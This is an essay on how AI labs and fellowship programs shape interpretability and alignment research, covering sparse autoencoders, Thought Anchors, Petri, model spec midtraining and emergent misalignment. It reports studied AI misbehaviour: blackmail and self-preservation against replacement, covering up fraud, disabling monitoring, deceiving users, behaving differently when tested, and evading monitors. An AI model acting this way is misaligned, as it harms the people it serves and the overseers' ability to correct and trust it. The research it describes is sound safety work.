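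SAEs made it easier to notice faults in datasets, such as ungrammatical sentences labeled as grammatical, though logistic regression could find the same faults with more effort. Kantamneni and Engels didn't rule out better SAEs in the future, and they wrote that the results were discouraging "because we really wanted SAEs to win!" So they probably didn't set out to justify a decision the team had already made.

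### Which sentences matter in a chain of thought

The second paper, *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), is about reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It asks which sentences in that chain most affect what follows. Most methods in mechanistic interpretability study how a model produces one token. *Thought Anchors* notes that a chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens and can vary by chance each time the same model reasons.

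Their main method tests a sentence by replacing it. The researchers cut the chain just before the sentence, have the model write another one, and let it continue to a final answer. They do this many times and keep the cases where the new sentence means something different, since a paraphrase would make any sentence look unimportant. Then they compare the answers with those the model gives when the original sentence stays. If, for example, a model is right 80% of the time with the original sentence and 30% of the time with a different one, the original clearly mattered.

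They worked through one case in detail, a question about how many binary digits (bits) the base-16 number 66666 needs. Each base-16 digit takes four bits, which suggests 20, but the first bit is a zero that doesn't count, so the answer is 19. The model began by heading toward 20. Its expected accuracy fell steadily between sentences 6 and 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where it started converting the number to decimal. Some earlier studies interrupted models and made them answer immediately. That method misses the importance of sentence 13, because at that point the model hasn't yet done the calculation that the sentence starts.

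Two other methods examine the model's internals, specifically its attention mechanism, which lets it draw on earlier text. One finds "receiver heads," the parts of this mechanism that concentrate on a few earlier sentences. The other stops the model from attending to a chosen sentence and checks which later sentences change. In the binary case, the second method linked sentence 12, where the model proposed rechecking its answer of 20, to sentence 43, where it identified a conflict between 19 and 20.

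The sentences with outsized influence, which the paper calls thought anchors, generally involved making plans or managing uncertainty, including backtracking. These two types made up about 30% of the sentences in the dataset. Calculation was the most common type, at 32.7%, but calculations were less often thought anchors. The paper describes the work as preliminary. A sentence's position in the chain distorts the receiver-head results, and blocking attention puts the model in a situation that did not occur in training.

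The paper acknowledges MATS and the members of Nanda's stream. It credits Bogdan and Macar with contributing to the research, engineering and writing, Nanda with being the main supervisor, and Conmy with proposing the replacement method. Conmy, a DeepMind employee and former fellow, therefore supplied a central idea, although it isn't clear who first suggested the topic. The two fellows continued the work with Nanda, Conmy and Senthooran Rajamanoharan of DeepMind. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2026) argues that interpreting a model's reasoning requires studying many possible continuations, since any one chain is only a single sample.

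### The DeepMind team changes direction

On March 26, 2025, the DeepMind team announced that it was giving SAEs lower priority. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) compared probes for detecting harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes were almost perfect. A probe using one SAE latent couldn't fit even the training data, and probes using about 20 fit it but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar prompts. Adapting the SAEs to chat data closed only about half the gap.

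Smith and colleagues called these results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own." They also cited the fellows' paper, along with other researchers' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behavior. For the time being, the team would explore other subjects, including how to interpret reasoning models and model organisms of deception. It still considered SAEs useful for investigating mysterious behavior.

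The larger change came in December, with Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its guiding goal. It now wanted to work on problems that had to be solved for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to go well, and to measure progress on concrete tasks. It also recommended trying simple methods first, even just reading a model's chain of thought.

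Its main example was from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behavior in the company's existing tests, but it was also good at recognizing when it was being tested. When researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behavior rose to about 8%. They had derived the pattern from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

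The DeepMind team said it wanted other researchers to adopt this approach. A commenter objected that asking for a theory of impact in advance discourages fundamental science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. The team acknowledged that undirected research might produce the biggest breakthroughs, and that its own members disagreed about how much of it to do. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argued that the team's position was an unstable compromise, and that researchers should commit either to understanding models or to improving metrics.

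Research on SAEs has continued elsewhere. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared them with random baselines and cited the team's negative results. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), by Jørgensen and Hansen of the Technical University of Denmark, argued that SAEs can beat simple methods at steering after all. The team has influenced the debate but can't decide what everyone else works on. Within MATS, ARC's stream still seeks the kind of systematic explanation of neural networks that Nanda has become pessimistic about.

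### Who moved first?

| Date | Nanda and his fellows | The DeepMind team |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | From mid-year, Nanda becomes more pessimistic about ambitious interpretability | Spends much of the year on SAEs |
| February 23, 2025 | Fellows release their negative results on SAE probes | |
| March 26, 2025 | | Gives SAEs lower priority and names reasoning models as a next subject |
| April to June 2025 | Fellows use GPT-4o to label sentences for *Thought Anchors*, then publish it | |
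| August 2025 | Nanda's call for applicants favors model biology, applied work and simple methods | |
| December 1, 2025 | | Announces its pragmatic approach |

On SAEs, the fellows published first and the team used their results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* came out about a month before the team's announcement, in which the team cited outside evidence as part of its reason for the change. The outsourcing reading doesn't explain this very well, because the fellows helped the lab decide what to stop doing.

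But the two projects weren't independent. Nanda and Rajamanoharan co-authored both, and both projects tested probes on Gemma models. Nanda's doubts about ambitious interpretability went back to mid-2024, before either result was public. Both groups were probably following up a question he and his colleagues already had.

The order was reversed for reasoning models. The team named them as a subject in March, and *Thought Anchors* followed in June. The fellows may have been following the team's plan, but they could have started before March, since the labeling in April and May dates only one part of the work.

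Fellows had a more indirect influence on the pragmatic approach. The December post illustrates the approach with three MATS projects that the team supervised. In one, Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang looked for a way to stop a model from learning a misleading cue when every training example contained it. They eventually did this by removing the unwanted concepts from the model's activations during training. In another, Constantin Venhoff and Iván Arcuschin compared a reasoning model with the base model it came from and found that the base model could already backtrack fairly well but was bad at judging when to do so.

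In the third project, Oscar Obeso and Javier Ferrando were studying hallucinations with SAEs when they found latents that showed whether a model recognized a person or thing. The team calls all three accounts "stylised," so the projects were probably messier than described. But they went well enough for the team to use them as examples for other researchers to follow.

Nanda's stream was also recruiting fellows for the new approach more than three months before the team publicly asked the rest of the field to adopt it. In his August call, Nanda told applicants to "start by doing the obvious thing" and warned against wasting effort on SAEs when a simpler method would do.

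### What is public about Google's role

There seems to be no public statement on whether Google reviews fellows' drafts or owns any of their work. The DeepMind team has addressed only its own independence. When it was asked, in effect, whether it was trying to prove its usefulness to Google, it answered that it had "a lot of autonomy to pursue long-term impact." Employees could be expected to say that, but there is some other evidence of the team's independence.

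*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) formally discloses that three of its six authors, including Nanda and Conmy, work for Google DeepMind, whose Gemini models they tested. It is less clear whether this was a fellowship project, although Arcuschin worked with the team through MATS on the comparison of reasoning and base models.

Arcuschin and colleagues asked 15 models 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and then the reverse. Models sometimes answered "no" to both and gave plausible arguments each time. Gemini 2.5 Flash makes this kind of mistake in the paper's opening example. Using strict criteria for a systematic contradiction, they found the highest rate, 13.49%, in OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Gemini 1.5 Pro had the third highest, at 6.54%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had a rate of 0.14%.

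This suggests that Google let its employees publish mildly unflattering results. It doesn't show whether Google would allow them to publish a result that seriously threatened a product, especially since Google's newer model ranked near the top.

Google could also shape the work through access to its internal resources. The fellows' SAE paper used models and SAEs that anyone could download, whereas the DeepMind team has looked through training transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro. The team says it considers such advantages when choosing projects and prefers those it is better placed to do than outsiders are. If Nanda applies the same reasoning to his stream, fellows would tend to get questions that don't require internal access, and Google would influence their agenda even without reviewing their proposals.

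### A lab agenda or Nanda's own?

Those who see this as a lab agenda can point to the people and tools involved. DeepMind employees supervised both fellowship papers, proposed a main method for one and built the SAEs for the other. The team used the results to help decide its own direction, and the lab employs at least one former fellow as a team leader. In its December post, the team described the MATS projects as ones "we supervised," which suggests it sees them as more than Nanda's own side projects.

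However, all of this would also be true if the agenda were Nanda's own and DeepMind had hired him to pursue it. His pessimism about ambitious interpretability began while his team was still spending much of its time on SAEs. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the December announcement, Nanda described the posts as ones "that I put out" about how "my team" was thinking. Nothing in the public record suggests that Google's management told him to drop SAEs or take up reasoning models.

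The personal explanation seems more likely, but it doesn't make the stream independent of the lab. Nanda has a large say in what DeepMind's interpretability researchers do, so his interpretability agenda will usually match the lab's. Google also decides whether to keep employing him and how large his team can be. If he moved to a nonprofit, DeepMind would lose a convenient source of evidence and recruits, but he could probably go on supervising much the same projects because many of them use open models.

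The network reading fits Nanda's stream best of the three. About 60 people have learned from him how to choose problems, some of them now teach others, and he advises MATS on which other mentors to accept. The widening reading also has some support, because Nanda is open to people without credentials and because MATS, an outside nonprofit, runs the program and pays the fellows. But the agreement among these researchers extends beyond Nanda's students. The DeepMind team credits Buck Shlegeris of Redwood and the academics Stephen Casper and Jacob Steinhardt with making many of the same arguments before it did.

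Fellows can still report results that are unwelcome to DeepMind. Kantamneni and Engels found that the SAEs DeepMind had built and released gave no advantage in the task they tested, and two DeepMind researchers co-authored the paper. Nanda already had doubts about SAEs by then, so he was receptive to the result. A fellow whose results favored complete reverse-engineering would be a harder test of how much disagreement the stream allows.

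## The Anthropic Fellows Program

Nanda's fellows work with a lab team, but MATS runs their program and pays them. Anthropic's own fellowship has no such independent organization. The company pays the fellows, supplies nearly all the mentors and decides which research areas are open. The outsourcing interpretation should fit this program better than any other, at least until a paper or tool is public and others can use it as they like.

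### From a pilot to several cohorts a year

In December 2024, Anthropic announced a six-month pilot, mainly for mid-career technical professionals who wanted to move into safety research. It planned for 10 to 15 fellows to start in mid-March 2025 and wanted each to finish with a paper as first or joint first author.

The program now lasts four months and takes several cohorts a year. If the pilot filled all 15 places, at least 185 of the 200-plus fellows came later. The program also now covers more than safety. In September 2026, USC Viterbi listed five tracks: AI safety, AI security, machine learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and a track on economics and policy at the Anthropic Institute. Work on performance or reinforcement learning might mainly help Anthropic train better models faster. A commenter raised a similar worry with Kairos. It isn't clear whether the 200-plus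 total includes fellows on those tracks.

### How a project starts

Constellation, which runs the Berkeley workspace that hosts fellows, manages applications and interviews for Anthropic. Applicants go through technical assessments, interviews and a research discussion. Anthropic says that its mentors then "pitch" their ideas to fellows, who choose a project and work closely with the mentor to shape it.

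How a fellow shapes a project can matter a good deal. Suppose a mentor pitches a study of whether AI monitors miss sabotage. The fellow might decide which kinds of sabotage to test, which models to use and what counts as a miss, and these decisions could determine the result. But the mentor has already chosen to study monitors. Anthropic's stream at MATS also lets fellows pitch their own ideas, whereas Anthropic mentions only mentors' pitches when it describes its own program.

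Anthropic named 15 potential mentors in a call for applicants with a January 2026 deadline. They included Ethan Perez, Kyle Fish and Fabien Roger, all of whom also mentored in the MATS megastream, so applicants to either program could end up choosing among the same people's ideas. People outside Anthropic occasionally mentor too. Owain Evans, who leads the nonprofit Truthful AI, was one of the mentors on the subliminal learning research, which found that a model can pass on traits through apparently unrelated data.

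Fellows rely on open models and public APIs (paid interfaces that let anyone send requests to a company's models), so other people can repeat their experiments fairly easily. This reliance also means that fellows usually can't check whether a finding holds in the company's own training, which only employees can see.

### Why 80% and 65% can both be right

In early 2026, Anthropic said that over 80% of fellows "in our previous cohorts" had produced papers, and a March 2026 posting repeated this. A later version of the text, which the University of Chicago reproduced for its students, applies the figure to only "one of our earlier cohorts." Anthropic now says that over 65% of all fellows have published work from their fellowship.

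The two rates cover different people and count different things. A fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, and "work" might include a tool or a blog post. Timing may matter more. If 200 people have taken part, 65% is 130. If 40 of them are still working or have only just finished, the same 130 are 81% of the remaining 160. One cohort was due to start in July 2026 and would still be at work in October, so this explanation is plausible if Anthropic counts current fellows. The newer tracks might also produce fewer papers.

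The fall from 80% to 65% is therefore weak evidence that later fellows do worse. But up to a third of fellows have no public work. Some of their projects presumably failed or are unfinished, but outsiders can't tell what these fellows were asked to study.

### Agentic misalignment

In the program's best-known study, fellows tested 16 frontier models as agents in simulated companies, where they could send emails and read sensitive information without asking anyone. In one scenario, the model reads in the company's emails that an executive called Kyle is about to have it wiped and is having an affair. The model can threaten to expose him, object through normal channels, or do as it is told. Models from several labs did harmful things, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's.

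The scenarios are fictional and push the model toward a dramatic choice, so the study is better evidence that models can behave this way than of how often they would. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic argue that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AIs in fiction. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

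Anthropic credits fellows with the agentic misalignment study, and its lead author, Aengus Lynch, later worked on a follow-up as a fellow. No public record shows who first proposed the idea, but the problem was already under discussion at Anthropic. Claude 4 was the first model family that the company assessed for alignment during training, and agentic misalignment was one of the problems it found.

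Anthropic then used the fellows' scenarios to test its training. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining temptations very similar to those in the scenarios, which only cut the average rate of misbehavior from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the AI also reasoned about its values cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens cut it to about 1%. The researchers matched that result with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This is more encouraging than a good score after training on near copies of the test, because the model had to apply what it learned to an unfamiliar situation.

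Outsiders have also used the study, adding a kind of test they thought might be missing. In the original scenarios, an agent threatens people who are defending a company's legitimate interests. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) keeps the simulated company but gives it an illegal aim. It found that agents covered up fraud and violent crime, which showed a gap in the models' training.

Three months later, the official follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), also covered help with fraud. It distinguishes between a model that pursues its own aims against instructions and one that goes along with a harmful request. The researchers may well have arrived at this independently. Two of the five are Anthropic employees, one is from MATS, one is from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and Lynch has moved to an organization called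 Theorem. They tested models from six developers and warned against ranking them by the results, because they had deliberately searched for failures and had tuned some scenarios to particular models.

### The circuit-tracing release

Fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, mentored by Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, worked on a public release of circuit-tracing tools. The tools draw attribution graphs, which partly reveal the steps a model took to produce an output by showing which internal features contributed to which others.

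Suppose a graph suggests that a model names the capital of Texas by combining a "Texas" feature with a "capital city" feature. A researcher can turn down the "Texas" feature, turn up the feature for another state, and see whether the answer changes to that state's capital. If it doesn't, the graph is probably missing something important. Users can also annotate graphs and trace circuits on any supported model.

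Ameisen, Lindsey and their colleagues described attribution graphs in March 2025, the month the first fellows were due to start, so Anthropic seems too generous in crediting the fellows with introducing the method as well as releasing it. The fellows' main contribution was probably to make an in-house method usable by people outside Anthropic, on models whose internals those people could inspect.

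That is a modest role in setting the agenda, and perhaps a larger one in spreading it. A PhD student who wants to explain how an open model does arithmetic can now use Anthropic's method without building it from scratch. Anthropic says the release has enabled this sort of work, but it names no outside users in describing the project, so it is hard to tell how much research the release has caused, or whether that research would otherwise have used a different method.

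### Petri

Petri is a tool that uses AI models to test other AI models. Researchers who want to know how a model behaves in some unusual situation would normally have to build the situation, run it many times and read the transcripts. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how the tool automates most of this:

1. A researcher writes a short "seed instruction" that describes a scenario and what to look for.
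2. An auditor model plays the user, invents the documents and software that the scenario needs, and talks to the target model. It can go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model scores the transcript on 36 default measures, such as deception of the user and self-preservation.
4. The researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the instruction.

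In one example, the auditor poses as a hospital administrator and gives the target model access to patient files. According to a memo in the files, administrators shut down AI systems that favor expensive treatments. The target also has a settings file that would let it switch off the administrators' monitoring, and the auditor tests whether it does so before recommending an expensive treatment.

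For the launch, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions. Five models each served as auditor, producing 555 transcripts per target. The same five judged every transcript, producing 2,775 sets of scores per target. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 roughly tied for the best results, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at worrying rates.

Anthropic's tool put the company's own newest model, Sonnet 4.5, in joint first place, so the result deserves some suspicion. Two of the five judges were Claude models. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges favored models from their own family, and it averaged scores across all five to reduce this bias. It also expected some of Sonnet 4.5's scores to look a little too good, because the model often seemed to realize it was being tested.

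The transcripts may be more useful than the scores. When the auditor placed evidence of wrongdoing in a fictional company's files, some models tried to report the company to outsiders. They sometimes did this even when the alleged wrongdoing was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean, which suggests that they were responding partly to familiar story patterns.

Petri came out of the Fellows Program, but Anthropic had already spent about a year building automated auditors and had used them on Claude 4. When Anthropic announced Petri's third version, it credited the program as a whole and didn't say which developers were fellows. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

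Petri also has the clearest outside user of the four projects, UK AISI, which tried an early version on Sonnet 4.5 and later made Petri a major part of how it tests whether models would sabotage AI research. UK AISI has influenced Petri too, since the tool is built on Inspect, UK AISI's testing software. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios in January. In May, Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that also maintains Inspect, IT Brief New Zealand reported. Anthropic said it wanted people to regard Petri's results as neutral.

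### Model spec midtraining

A model spec describes how a developer wants its model to behave. Anthropic calls its spec a constitution. Developers usually teach a spec by fine-tuning a model on examples of good behavior, but the same examples can be consistent with several motives, and the model may learn the wrong one.

Two fellows, Chloe Li and Nevan Wichers, worked on a remedy with three advisers from Anthropic. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) describes an added stage between a model's initial training on large amounts of text and its fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it.

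In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned two copies of Meta's Llama 3.1-8B on the same cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie. Beforehand, they had trained one copy on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for American things. After fine-tuning, the first copy preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

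The more serious test used the agentic misalignment scenarios and two open models from Alibaba's Qwen family. The fellows wrote a spec about self-preservation that explains, among other things, how a fear of being shut down can distort judgment. The figures show how often the models misbehaved:

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intervention | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
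| Midtraining followed by fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

Midtraining also reduced the number of fine-tuning examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. But with enough examples that included written reasoning, fine-tuning alone also brought Qwen3-32B close to zero. Li and colleagues say that harder tests are needed to find out whether midtraining still helps at that scale.

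The fellows also used the method to compare specs. A spec that only listed rules sometimes led models to distort their own safety policies to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with bare rules, 12% with more detailed rules, and 2% when the spec explained the values behind the rules. The result favors Anthropic's constitution, which relies more on explaining values, over OpenAI's spec, which relies more on rules, although the fellows tested their own short specs and not either company's document.

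Three days after the fellows' post, Kutasov and colleagues published *Teaching Claude Why*, whose authors include all three of the fellows' advisers. It reports that since Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, Anthropic had trained its production models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. In experiments, such training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The company was therefore using a method closely related to midtraining months before the fellows published. The fellows may still have influenced the company privately, but it seems more likely that they were studying an idea it already believed in.

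The main outside response came in September, when Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) published *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They built a fictional setting where a model assigns ships to trading runs, either by picking the cheapest option or by following a charter of egalitarian rules. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about the charter, then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the cheapest option also followed the charter. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time, much as Li and colleagues would predict.

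Then they changed 164 of the examples, or 2%, to favor profit. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time, even though it still endorsed the charter in conversation about as much as before. For two rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated, midtraining raised compliance from 19% to 53%, which is still far from reliable. A real company's training data could easily contain a few examples that reward cutting corners, so this is a serious problem for anyone hoping midtraining will make up for flaws in later stages.

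The two groups also got different results from reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of their documents lasted through it and even grew. In the outside experiments by Baines and colleagues, it nearly wiped out the effect when the model answered without written reasoning. These findings may not conflict, because Anthropic rewarded harmless behavior, which agrees with its documents, while Baines and colleagues rewarded choices that fit either motive. They said their methods might not match what labs do, and that more openness from the labs would help settle the matter.

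### Do fellows follow the recommended list?

Anthropic published *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* in January 2025, two months before the first fellows were due to start. In it, members of the company's Alignment Science team each described problems they thought important. The document covers evaluating models' capabilities and alignment, how models think, the effects of a model's persona, whether written reasoning is faithful, AI control, oversight of very capable systems, and resistance to attacks. It also has shorter entries on removing dangerous knowledge and governing groups of AI agents.

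Because the list came first, comparing it with the fellows' projects gives a rough check on how closely they follow the company's stated wishes. Three more projects belong in the comparison. SLEIGHT-Bench collects transcripts of bad behavior that AI monitors fail to catch. In another, fellows built agents that found $4.6 million worth of vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that move money on a blockchain. For *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025), a fellow and four co-authors used over 300,000 queries to find contradictions and ambiguities in specs.

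| Fellows' project | Nearest recommended direction | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic misalignment | Evaluating alignment | Close |
| Petri | Evaluating alignment | Close |
| SLEIGHT-Bench | Using one AI to monitor another | Close |
| Model spec midtraining | How persona affects behavior in new situations | Fairly close |
| Stress-testing model specs | How persona affects behavior in new situations | Loose |
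| Smart contract exploits | Evaluating capabilities | Loose |
| Circuit tracing | Understanding how models think | Loose |
| Subliminal learning | None | No clear match |

These ratings are judgment calls. Midtraining is rated well because the list includes a proposal to use synthetic data to give similar models different personas and then compare them, which is nearly what the cheese experiment does. Circuit tracing is rated poorly because the list refers readers elsewhere for that kind of interpretability, and its proposals are mostly for other approaches.

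Half of the projects fit Anthropic's list of research directions well, but the list is so broad that much of the empirical safety research done anywhere would fit some part of it. Anthropic also wrote that it was not necessarily working on or supporting these directions, and that it lacked the capacity to pursue many of them. If fellows mainly worked on the directions Anthropic could not pursue, their research should look different from the company's own.

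Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog published just over 50 posts from February 2025 to July 2026, by employees as well as fellows. They touch on most of the topics on the list, including honesty, the faithfulness of written reasoning and the removal of dangerous knowledge. But no post is obviously about anomaly detection, which means automatically noticing when a model is behaving strangely. The closest post to the topic of governing groups of agents is a study showing that teams of agents can be less aligned than single ones, which describes the problem more than it solves it. Several posts are about changing what models believe by training them on synthetic documents. This is the technique behind midtraining, but it has no heading on the list. The fellowship also offers projects on model welfare and AI security, neither of which has its own heading.

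The mentors' own work is a better guide to what fellows do. Anthropic describes its alignment team's main areas as alignment training, and evaluation and oversight. Midtraining is part of alignment training, while Petri and agentic misalignment are part of evaluation and oversight. The circuit tracing project came from the interpretability researchers who mentored it.

In one apparent match, the research came before the recommendation. The list recommends defenses that adapt to attackers, and Anthropic credits a fellow with the rapid-response method for blocking new jailbreaks. But the blog lists the paper on that method in November 2024, before both the list and the first cohort. The paper probably came from one of the collaborations that preceded the program, so the recommendation may reflect work that had already gone well.

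### The case for calling it lab-directed

Anthropic paid for the work and chose the mentors, nearly all from its own staff, and the mentors proposed the problems. Anthropic also used at least three of the four main outputs, or something very close to them. It used Petri in its assessments and agentic misalignment as a test, and it trained its production models on documents like the fellows'. There is no good evidence in any of the four cases that a fellow brought the company a question it wasn't already interested in.

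The two papers on training documents suggest a division of labor between fellows and employees. Fellows ran experiments on Llama and Qwen that anyone can read about and repeat. Employees worked on Claude and decided what went into the product. Fellows may be free to run their experiments as they choose, but only employees can act on the results.

Fellows have some collective power, but only to turn down what Anthropic offers. A project that nobody picks presumably doesn't get carried out, so if every cohort ignored model welfare, mentors in that area would struggle to get their projects done.

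Anthropic says openly that fellows' projects should match its priorities, so readers can take that into account. This is better than a lab influencing outside researchers without telling anyone. The company could also reasonably argue that its researchers know which problems are urgent because they see the models first. That is a good reason to let them propose much of the research, though not necessarily all of it.

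### What Anthropic no longer controls

Anthropic has much less say, however, once a tool or paper is out. Meridian Labs now develops Petri, and a government institute uses it to test companies' models, including Anthropic's, for sabotage. Anyone who can pay for the API calls can write and run scenarios that Anthropic would not have thought of or would have preferred not to see. The circuit-tracing tools and the midtraining code are also public.

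Public methods can still spread a lab's assumptions. Petri's 36 default measures cover behavior that had come up in Anthropic's own research, and they involve contestable judgments. For instance, Anthropic thinks today's models generally shouldn't report wrongdoing to outsiders on their own initiative. Users who disagree can rewrite the judge's instructions, and Anthropic encourages them to, but busy people often keep the defaults. Many groups could therefore use Petri independently and still all look for the same behavior.

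The two outside papers reduce Anthropic's influence over the agenda in different ways. The public description of the method helped Baines and colleagues reach a conclusion that Anthropic can hardly have hoped for. But they spent a lot of computing power checking an idea that a lab had made prominent, so their criticism, though valuable, keeps attention on the lab's question. *I must delete the evidence* moves further from the lab's agenda because it uses the study as a starting point for a different question, about what agents do when a company's interests conflict with the law. If most work that builds on fellows' papers did the same, the program would be widening the field despite how its projects start.

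Outsiders working from a public paper can show that midtraining is fragile in a game about trading ships, but only Anthropic can determine whether Claude has the same weakness. Its researchers have described their training in some detail, including approaches that failed, which is more than they had to do. But they have not released the full training method, and until they or another lab let an outside group test it, outsiders will have to rely on the company's judgment of whether its fellows' idea works.

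## Emergent misalignment, a finding from outside the labs that the labs took up

Anthropic's fellows usually start from a question that someone at the company has pitched. Research on emergent misalignment, by contrast, started at Truthful AI, Owain Evans's nonprofit in Berkeley. By the end of 2025, researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all published work that built on it, so the case gives some idea of whether outsiders can change what labs study.

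### How one bad habit spread

In February 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's stronger models, on 6,000 examples of one kind of bad behavior. In each example, a user who seems to be a novice asks for help with code, such as a program that copies a file, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

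The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began to behave badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When a user said they were bored, it sometimes suggested taking a lot of sleeping pills. When the researchers asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, it sometimes listed leading Nazis. Evans told the podcast AXRP (2025) that the model also lied more often and repeated more conspiracy theories.

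The researchers asked the model open-ended questions and had automated graders score the answers for misalignment and coherence. Coherence mattered because Evans at first suspected that the training had simply broken the model, which could have made some of its random answers look malicious. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time after the training, and the newer GPT-4.1 did so up to 50% of the time, according to an Italian news report, MeteoWeb's *La scienza dimostra come l’intelligenza artificiale può diventare malvagia* (2026). These rates depend heavily on the questions, the grader and the cutoff for a bad answer. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) also reports that two models with similar overall rates can misbehave in different ways.

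Betley and colleagues then changed the data to find the cause. Evans described two controls in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*. A model trained on secure code stayed aligned. A model trained on insecure code that the user had requested, for instance for a computer security class, also mostly stayed aligned. The misalignment therefore seems to come from training a model to give insecure code to unsuspecting users, rather than from training it to write insecure code as such.

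Weaker models showed much less of the effect with this dataset. Evans thinks this is partly because a model has to notice the security hole, and understand that the user doesn't know about it, before it can learn that the behavior is malicious. Other datasets have since produced the effect in weaker models, and Evans says nobody fully understands the variation.

### An accident that needed lab products

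Evans told AXRP that emergent misalignment was "discovered in a way by accident." His group was studying whether models can describe their own habits and wanted another habit to test. Evans suggested a dataset of secure and insecure code from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 Anthropic paper whose lead author was Evan Hubinger. The researchers asked models trained on the insecure code to rate their own alignment from 0 to 100, and they gave low scores. Betley wondered whether the models really were misaligned, tried some unrelated questions, and got the shocking answers. When the group later described the experiment to other people without revealing the result, those people did not predict it.

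The Center on Long-Term Risk, another nonprofit, says in *A Case for Model Persona Research* that its agenda on malicious personas motivated its past research on emergent misalignment. This gives a slightly different impression, but the two accounts are compatible if the center means the work it did after Betley's discovery, or its reasons for pursuing the discovery further. In either case, the agenda belonged to a nonprofit.

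The fellowships' role in the discovery is less clear. Nine people wrote the version that *Nature* published in January 2026. Evans, the senior author, has mentored Anthropic fellows, but public accounts of the discovery don't establish whether any of his co-authors were fellows when they did this work. The safest conclusion is that researchers at a nonprofit made the discovery, possibly with some help from a fellowship.

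The experiment relied on data and models from several labs. The original data came from Anthropic's paper. OpenAI supplied GPT-4o and a fine-tuning service, since outsiders cannot download the model. The researchers also found the effect in an open model from Alibaba. If OpenAI hadn't let customers fine-tune its stronger models, Betley might have seen only a weak effect and dropped the investigation. A lab can therefore influence outside research through what it sells, without proposing a question or paying anyone.

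### OpenAI looks for the cause

OpenAI's follow-up, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, June 2025), showed that the effect wasn't limited to code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other areas, including health, law and car maintenance. When a user needed money quickly, a model trained to give bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. These results came even though OpenAI's grader was stricter than Betley's and did not count, for example, a desire for more power as misalignment.

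They also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a reasoning model. In the earlier experiments, the model learned to imitate text that another model had written badly on purpose, so it might have been copying that other model's character. o3-mini received only a score for each of its own answers, but it still became misaligned. This suggests that the original model already had some representation of a malicious character that training could strengthen.

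To look for that character inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, the dictionary-like tool that Nanda's fellows had tested a few months earlier. Their method had four steps:

1. Give the same questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and record how much the activity of each dictionary item (latent) changes.
2. Take the 1,000 latents, out of 2.1 million, whose activity rose the most.
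3. Add each one artificially to the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and subtract it from the misaligned models to see whether they improve.
4. Read the texts that most activate the latents that pass this test.

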